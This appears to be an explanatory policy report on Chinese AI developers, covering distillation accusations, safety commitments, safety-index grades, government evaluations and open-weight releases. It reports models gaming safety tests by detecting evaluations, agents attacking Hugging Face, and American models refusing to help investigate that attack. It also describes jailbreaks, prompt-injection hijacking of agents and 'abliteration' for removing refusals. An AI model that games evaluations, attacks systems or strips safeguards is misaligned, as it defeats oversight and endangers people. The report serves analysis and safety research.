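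On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of running the campaigns. The agencies wrote that this was "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

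*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who called an earlier accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is not a neutral expert, since he used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

The American accusers have interests too, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheaper Chinese models and would gain if Washington restricted those models. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's figures, because they come from its own account records. The agencies' agreement makes the accusations somewhat more credible, since they can gather their own intelligence, but they work for a government that was already threatening sanctions. The accusations are detailed enough that large-scale copying probably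 took place, but it is less certain which company ran each campaign.

### How much of China's progress does this explain?

Counts of exchanges show how much material a lab collected, but not how much that material improved its models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The American agencies nevertheless called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. They also noted that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Just Security makes the more modest claim that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

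Kimi K3 shows why the stronger claim is doubtful. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. But Anthropic released Fable to the public only in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to copy Fable. That is enough time to influence the last stages of training but hardly enough to account for the whole model. Moonshot may have copied older Claude models for longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president would not confirm the charge, although his company had good reason to welcome it.

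Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American labs get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zhang Yiming, founder of TikTok's creator ByteDance, barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance is also the only major Chinese lab that Anthropic has not accused of distillation. If the report is right, ByteDance's leaders thought that copying would save time but that they could build competitive models without it. The most likely conclusion is that distillation shortens the gap by some months, though nobody has measured how many, and that the rest of Chinese labs' progress comes from their own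 work.

### Safeguards that also stop copying

Holding a model back makes it much harder to distill. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it has not released to the general public. This is good evidence that withholding a model can protect the lead as well as the public, although Anthropic can only report the attempts it notices. Limited release also does not guarantee that unauthorized users stay out. In April, Anthropic was investigating claims that some had gained access to Mythos, according to Security Management.

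Safeguards on a public model can also help protect the lead. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. In this case a measure against misuse also protected Anthropic's advantage, contrary to what the strong version of the argument against restraint predicts.

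But it did not keep the ability out of China for long. Ruberry (2026) notes in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that by the end of September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos at hacking. Mythos dates from April, so this roughly fits Barry's estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Zhipu may have got the rest from the other American lab or worked it out for itself. If it came from the other lab, American labs with weak safeguards are giving away part of the lead that others are protecting.

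Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model does not inherit its safeguards but can acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects. Making distillation harder therefore reduces misuse as well as competition.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) treats distillation as central to the AI race. It says Chinese labs have world-class talent, but that they have stayed close because they get around chip controls and copy American models. If Washington stops both, Anthropic thinks America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the scenario where Washington doesn't, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster.

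A lead of that size could provide the extra year or two Amodei wants for safety work. But the paper gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic asks Congress to make clear that illicit distillation is illegal, and wants American labs to be able to share information about it with each other and the government. It also argues that tighter chip controls would make copying harder, because even distillation needs a minimum amount of computing power.

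None of Anthropic's policy requests would require labs to protect their weights better. This is strange, because stolen weights would give China more than distillation does. Such a requirement would cost Anthropic money, while the measures it requests mostly burden its competitors. Some of the strictest protections are also beyond what one company can build, so it would be natural to ask the government for them.

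### What security costs

Securing model weights makes research slower and more awkward. Labs have to keep fewer copies, give fewer people access and add more checks before a researcher can use a model. At the highest security levels, they may have to isolate whole computer networks, which also makes it harder to serve customers.

Tighter security also reduces access for outside safety researchers. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers, so labs have reason to be cautious. Each evaluator embedded in a lab would be another person who could leak information or be exploited by a spy. But evaluators could do most of their work on the lab's own computers without being able to take the weights out, and they could also check whether the lab's security is as good as it says.

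Measures against distillation create a different problem because they can hinder safety research. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text, which makes the reasoning less useful to copy but also harder for outside researchers to examine for signs of misalignment. The American agencies recommend that labs subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. But a safety researcher who sends thousands of strange questions can look a lot like a copier, and a lab that guessed wrong would give that researcher false results.

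Even perfect weight security wouldn't stop people from carrying knowledge out of a lab. According to Axios, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Researchers also change jobs, and no lab can stop them from remembering what they learned.

Some Western companies publish their model weights. Bessent wants more American open-weight models to compete with China's, but anyone in China can download the American ones too. Releasing weights is less damaging than a theft as long as the open models are well behind the best closed ones. Washington would directly contradict itself if it encouraged some companies to release their strongest models while asking others to guard theirs against Chinese spies.

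Published research also crosses borders in both directions. DeepSeek, for example, described how it trained R1. A lab that guards its weights can still publish its safety methods, but some of those methods also make models more capable, so the lab has to decide case by case which results to share.

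## What Chinese developers have signed

Zhipu, which Anthropic accuses of trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities, was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Seoul Commitments in May 2024. The British government added MiniMax, 01.AI and two American companies on February 7, 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) found the new names in an update to a document on the government's website, and the responsible ministry did not answer its questions. People still often call Zhipu the only Chinese signatory, probably because the government announced the additions so quietly.

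Three Chinese companies have signed, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot have not. Sources disagree about whether even Zhipu has published the safety framework it promised. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded a Zhipu framework in November 2025, but a month later METR counted no Chinese company among those with published frameworks.

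### Why Zhipu signed and others did not

There is little public evidence about Zhipu's reasons. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul Commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, so at least some of the companies that didn't sign had the chance to. He doesn't name them, and he cautions that they may still have been interested.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are start-ups, though Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Zhipu and MiniMax. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, is a former executive at Google and Microsoft. A start-up looking for foreign customers and investors may gain more from an international pledge than Alibaba or Tencent would, but that is only a guess.

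Another possible explanation is that some of the companies that did not sign in Seoul objected to the forum more than to the promises. Singer writes that Chinese institutions often issue their own version of an international idea before they accept the international one, because a policy needs recognizably Chinese roots to last. For example, Beijing launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The companies that were approached before Seoul had no Chinese version to sign. Seven months later there was one, and 16 companies that had not signed in Seoul signed it, although it also required less of them.

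Signing brought Zhipu no visible favor from the US government. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed in Seoul, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, alleging that its research helped modernize the Chinese military. American organizations need a license to trade with a listed company or transfer technology to it. In March the department also listed the Beijing Academy of AI, which had just helped found China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes.

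These listings did not concern AI safety, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul Commitments about three weeks after Zhipu was listed. But Elmgren, Singer and Guest (*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 2025) expect a listing to discourage even the non-commercial contact that the rules allow. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), people in China's AI industry now request removal from the list more often than any other goodwill gesture.

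### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued the Chinese version on December 24, 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, drafted the text, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, called the text the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on the subject.

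The signatories made six promises:

1. Set up a safety team under a named leader, manage risks throughout development and use, set "realistic" risk baselines, and take appropriate precautions with open-source releases.
2. Have specialists try to make each model misbehave (red-teaming) before releasing or updating it.
3. Protect training data from tampering, and protect business secrets and users' data from leaks.
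4. Monitor the hardware and software that run AI systems, test them with simulated break-ins, and prepare a response to security incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. Research the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, including bias and "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

Data and infrastructure may seem out of place in a safety pledge, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

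The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists its 17 signatories by registered company name, so some well-known developers are easy to miss. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" in an unofficial English translation, and ByteDance appears only through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. The others are Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, and two state telecoms groups, China Mobile and China Telecom.

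By July 2025 five more companies had joined: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them was a leading model developer. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026.

| Developer | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | Signed | Signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent | Not signed | Signed |
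| Moonshot, StepFun, Xiaomi | Not signed | Not signed by January 2026 |

Moonshot is the most important non-signatory, because its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. It seems to have promised nothing, as some American critics say of Chinese labs in general, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have made commitments.

### Compared with the Seoul text

Like the Seoul text, the Chinese one is voluntary and sets no penalties. The two overlap on red-teaming, transparency and internal organization, but differ on several other points:

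| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | The company's AI models in general |
| Testing | Red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release or update, with priority to reasoning and to uses such as medicine, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines |
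| If safeguards fall short | In the extreme, no development or deployment | No equivalent |
| Security | Unreleased model weights and insider threats | Data, software and hardware, with no mention of weights |
| Open-source releases | No specific promise | Appropriate precautions |
| Transparency | A published safety framework and updates on how the company applies it | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks |
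| Organization | Roles, responsibilities and resources | A safety team and a named leader |
| Outsiders | An explanation of their part in assessing risks, and incentives to report flaws | Oversight by "all stakeholders", without details |

The texts differ most in what a company must do after a bad test result. Suppose red-teamers find that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The Seoul text requires the company to hold the model back if no safeguard is good enough. Under the Chinese text, the company must follow its own procedure for reducing risks and tell the public about any that remain, but it can still release the model. A company following the Chinese text might not even run that test, since the text prioritizes reliability in ordinary uses and does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

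The Chinese text is stronger than the Seoul text in two ways. It promises "appropriate" precautions for open-source releases, which is how most Chinese labs publish their best models, although each company can decide what is appropriate. It also applies to models a few months behind the frontier, which criminals can still misuse but a literal reading of the Seoul text would exempt.

Signatories of the Chinese text promised to disclose their safety measures and their models' risks, but they can keep this transparency promise without publishing test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) covers nine leading developers, seven of which have signed the text.

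Singer suggests that the Chinese text lacks red lines because Beijing wanted AI to strengthen the economy and, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, was anxious not to appear to be overregulating. But red lines are not taboo in China. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets them for cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and other dangers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that in the same month Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed a statement by leading scientists that called for verifiable red lines worldwide. He signed as an individual, so his signature did not commit StepFun to anything.

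In writing, a careful Western lab and DeepSeek have accepted similar obligations for testing and internal organization. Only the Western lab has also promised to stop in an extreme case, which is the promise most likely to make it lose its lead. This difference was greater in December 2024, before the leading American labs weakened their pledges to pause.

### From pledge to regulation

Singer thinks the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, because many of the promises match and some of the wording is identical. CAICT's next actions support his view. It asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by March 15, 2025, so that it could collect good practice for the industry. Concordia AI reports that CAICT referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy when it encouraged companies to share how they evaluate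 risk.

This is modest evidence that Western safety commitments influence Chinese companies that never signed them. A Western lab that loosens its framework may therefore weaken an example that Chinese officials use.

Singer also thinks the Commitments may foreshadow regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote an earlier industry pledge. He says these became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore take an AIIA pledge more seriously than its vague wording seems to warrant, especially since the Asia Society found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter.

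One precedent is weak evidence, though, and those rules dealt with products already in wide use rather than catastrophes that have not happened. Even if officials turned the 2024 text into law unchanged, it would contain no thresholds and no duty to stop.

### Did DeepSeek leave a second round?

On July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, helped present a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It came from members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, research labs and think tanks formed that February to represent China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes.

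The first five promises stayed the same in substance. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in identifying and preventing risks. The sixth now includes assessing how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations, which brings it closer to the Seoul commitments. But the revision removed the reference to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the 2024 text came to mentioning misalignment.

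In their October 2025 article, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If DeepSeek had withdrawn within a year, that would be a bad sign for every Chinese pledge. A reader replied beneath the article that the "second round" was only the AIIA's plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original promises.

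The reader seems to be right that no companies signed the Framework. The announcement and full text, republished by Secrss (2025), name no company signatories. In them, CAICT said it would work with the companies that had already signed the Commitments, through disclosure and testing. Its January 2026 report counts 22 signatories for the Commitments and none for the Framework. "Work plan" understates a document with seven promises, but DeepSeek does not seem to have dropped out, because there was apparently no new round of signatures.

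It is harder to confirm that DeepSeek disclosed its practices. CAICT says 18 companies did so in July 2025, but does not name them all in its report. Together they described 43 practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to reveal much about any one company.

### New pledges in 2026

Chinese developers have not joined the newer Western arrangements. None has signed the EU's Code of Practice or joined the Frontier Model Forum, and only American companies signed the White House Accord. China's national radio broadcaster covered the accord in 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), whose headline calls it a "self-discipline" agreement, the usual Chinese term for an industry pledge.

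Fortune (2026) reports that Indian companies and global frontier developers signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the summit India hosted in February 2026, the next after Paris. Chinese developers are unlikely to have signed, since TIME described China as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

Chinese companies made several new promises at home, mostly about AI agents. In July, an industry association released a pact on how agents should handle personal information (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). That month's World AI Conference produced an initiative on trust and connections between agents (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development*, 2026).

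The broadest of these pledges followed on November 4, when 20 organizations, including CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Four concern trust, security, internal oversight and user protection. The other four would help agents from different companies work together or spread the use of agents in industry and society.

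The convention came four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its measures on security and oversight could help prevent a similar attack in China, but none of its eight measures, as ChinaTechNews describes them, would require a company to hold back an agent it could not control.

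## What Chinese developers do in practice

When Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, it promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its latest AI Safety Index until June 3, 2026, and found none, which made Zhipu well over a year late. METR was therefore probably right to leave Zhipu off its list six months earlier. Mistral made the same promise in Seoul and hasn't kept it either.

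Most other leading Chinese developers never promised a framework. In the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, they promised to red-team models before release and tell the public about the risks. The table compares the conduct of six of them with that of three Western developers. The Institute did not grade Moonshot, MiniMax or Tencent, so their entries in the first column are based on METR's December 2025 count.

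| Developer | Safety framework published | Dangerous-capability tests reported | Outside testing | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | No | Hacking, for GLM-5.3 | US and British governments, after release | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | Very little | US government, after release | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | Very little | A Chinese state think tank | Most, but not Qwen3.7 |
| Moonshot | No | Unclear | US and British governments, before it released Kimi K3's weights | Yes |
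| MiniMax | No | Unclear | Concordia AI | Yes |
| Tencent | No | Unclear | Unclear | Some |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Some, but no independent audit | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, the broadest range | Yes, partly after wide internal use | Not its strongest |
| Mistral | No | Very little | Very little | Many |

### How little they publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review reports that the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, and that only nine of those results were available by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

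The percentage probably makes these companies look worse than they are. The count begins more than three years before the Chinese commitments. It also includes an average of about 95 releases per company, many of which must be minor variants that hardly need their own reports. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American labs, and companies may have run tests without publishing the results. But nine results by launch day is very few, given that most of these companies promised to disclose their models' risks.

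DeepSeek-R1 illustrates the delay. DeepSeek released the weights for anyone to download in January 2025 and published detailed safety results eight months later, in September, with its paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous answers and that further training could remove its protections.

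According to the Asia Society, some people in China's AI industry say that scarce computing power limits how much they test their models. If so, American chip controls have the side effect of making Chinese models somewhat less safe. But the shortage is only a partial excuse, since testing a model takes much less computing power than training it, and publishing the results takes almost none.

### The AI Safety Index

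The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute gathered public documents, benchmark scores and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Zhipu and four American companies replied, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the areas they specialize in. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades into scores from 0 to 4.3.

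| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
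| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Zhipu and Alibaba score much better on current harms than on risk assessment. The current harms grade depends heavily on how their models behave in standard safety tests, where they are not far behind OpenAI and Google. The risk assessment grade depends on what companies disclose about their own testing for dangerous abilities. The Institute admits that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so a company with an F may be running tests without publishing the results.

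The reviewers wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership on safety. They called it "complete passivity" to leave the safety of highly advanced AI entirely to the government. They gave Zhipu some credit for being more open than other Chinese companies and for preparing to respond to incidents, and they credited Alibaba for disclosing more about its models' misalignment.

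They were also hard on the Western leaders. None of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished some of their tests. No company scored above D+ on its plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people, and Meta, xAI, Mistral and all three Chinese companies failed.

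The Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and this affects two of its 37 indicators. One is whether a company has endorsed a statement the Institute organized in October 2025 calling for a ban. The other is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. Two indicators can't explain a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

Chinese labs did not appear to be catching up on safety between the winter and summer editions. Zhipu fell from D to D-, DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Alibaba stayed at D-. Zhipu's grade fell even though the Future of Life Institute had praised it in December for sharing more about how it assesses risk. However, the evidence for the summer edition ends before Zhipu's most cautious release, GLM-5.3.

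### A Chinese framework with red lines

The best Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework comes from a research institute. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, covers seven dangers:

- cyberattack
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between models

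For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses it. If a model crosses the red line, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both, which is close to the strongest promise in the Seoul text.

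The lab has also tested models against these lines. In its first round, in 2025, recent frontier models crossed some yellow lines but no red ones. In a later round, in 2026, the lab found that newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion and manipulation, and that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of its training data was false.

None of the six Chinese companies in the first table has published anything like this. Government restrictions probably don't explain why, since a state-backed lab was free to publish it.

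### What outside tests have found

Chinese and American government bodies have both found weak safeguards in Chinese models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in July 2025 CAICT, the state think tank that drafted the Chinese commitments, assessed 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. CAICT's job includes promoting Chinese industry, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a new round that companies register for, so a company with weak models can choose not to take part.

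Two months later, the American agency CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

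Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers several kinds of test:

- **Malicious questions about hacking.** The testers put 30 requests to the model, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them either way.
- **Building attacks as an agent.** The testers gave it 10 tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working attack. It never refused.
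- **Sensitive biology.** It answered more often than the American models, and in more detail, but less often than other Chinese models. The testers did not check whether the answers were correct.
- **Hijacking.** None of 31 public attacks took control of an agent running on it. It withstood attacks designed specifically for it better than other open-weight models did, but not as well as the American ones.

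GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound criminal. It will still do much of the same work if the user describes it as a technical task. Some of this compliance is reasonable, since defenders also build attacks to test their own systems.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls and put Zhipu on the Entity List, so CAISI has an interest in showing that Chinese models are unsafe or inferior. But it also reported GLM-5.2's good results, which makes the bad ones more credible.

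More importantly, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu adds to its own service. For the safeguard tests, it used the American models as the public gets them, with their makers' filters on. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal could use, but it is unfair to Zhipu as a measure of how carefully each company runs its service.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had similar gaps. The UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or break into systems. They tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so this shows only that the model could attack small, badly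 protected companies. The two governments published their findings on July 23, 2026, and Moonshot released the weights four days later.

### Are Chinese models getting safer?

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same tests on Chinese and Western models over time. Its risk index accounts for both a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards. The first edition of *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed at low risk, while the risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. Across all the models, the highest recorded risk rose over the year by 31 percent for cyberattack and 50 percent for loss of control.

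In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of its platform on July 19. Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold by August and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

These findings do not necessarily conflict, because such an index rises when models become more capable, even if they also refuse more. A model that refuses twice as many dangerous requests may still be riskier if it is much better at carrying out the ones it accepts. Concordia advises Chinese companies on safety and wrote the Shanghai framework with the Shanghai AI Lab, so it has some interest in making both the danger and the Chinese response look serious.

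All these results may make the newest models look safer than they are. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the testing group Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when someone was evaluating them. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Chinese and Western models increasingly share this ability, which makes both harder to test.

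### Zhipu's two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously delayed an open release publicly on safety grounds (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

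Zhipu was also unusually frank about the danger. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, quotes test results that the company published with the model. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building a working attack, the score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Zhipu wrote that these abilities had developed faster than it expected. This wording slightly plays down the company's own role, since Axios reports that it had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws.

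Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 57.2 when CAISI ran ExploitBench, roughly similar to Zhipu's model, though the two test setups may have differed. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners and never released the weights. Zhipu also started with selected partners but let everyone download its model two weeks later.

Two weeks gives defenders very little time. If they repair a tenth of vulnerable systems each month, they will have repaired only about 5 percent by the time the weights come out. Zhipu also helped defenders by offering to scan the code of open-source projects, and it says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

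The license also does little to stop criminals. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the license requires a security review only for organizations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to sell access to the model. This affects companies like Amazon or Microsoft, but a hacker running GLM-5.3 on rented chips needs no review and would ignore the requirement if it applied.

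### Why open weights undo safeguards

The biggest difference between Chinese and leading American labs is that Chinese labs release their models' weights, because this limits what every other precaution can achieve. Zhipu, for example, added three protections to GLM-5.3: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two run on Zhipu's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

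Safety training comes with the weights, but users can undo it. The training adjusts the weights so that the model is likely to refuse certain requests. To undo this, anyone with the weights can train the model a little more on examples of dangerous questions and helpful answers. Another method, which CAISI mentions, is "abliteration". The user records the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and on harmless ones, finds the pattern that separates the two, and edits the weights to cancel it. The model then rarely refuses but keeps most of its abilities.

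CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, tests before launch matter more for Chinese labs than for Anthropic, but Chinese labs rarely publish any.

Open weights have safety benefits too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models made them refuse to help. Researchers can also study an open model without asking its developer for permission.

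### Why Chinese labs release them anyway

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Releasing their own models openly then helped them win users abroad. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. A foreign company that doesn't want to send its data to China can run a downloaded model on its own computers. This also helps labs that are short of chips, because those users supply their own computing power.

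The Chinese government has reasons to approve of open models. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* points out that officials have warned against "disorderly competition" in AI, and that open models spare companies from each paying for the same training. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that people who build on Chinese technology may come to view China more favorably. It concludes that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

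Labs showed some signs of becoming less open in 2026. AI Under Heaven notes that Alibaba kept Qwen3.7 closed. Moonshot and Zhipu now sell access to a new model before they release its weights. The wait was 11 days for Kimi K3, 14 for GLM-5.3 and 12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Only Zhipu gave safety as its reason. Moonshot's reasons may be commercial, since a lab can charge more while no one else can run its new model.

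Alibaba promised in July to release the weights of Qwen3.8, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was open by November. Xi Jinping praised "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in July, though AI Under Heaven argues that this broad political slogan does not guarantee that the best models will always be open. The pressure to close them may come from the state rather than the labs. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says officials may introduce different rules for different levels of risk.

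### Have the two sides converged?

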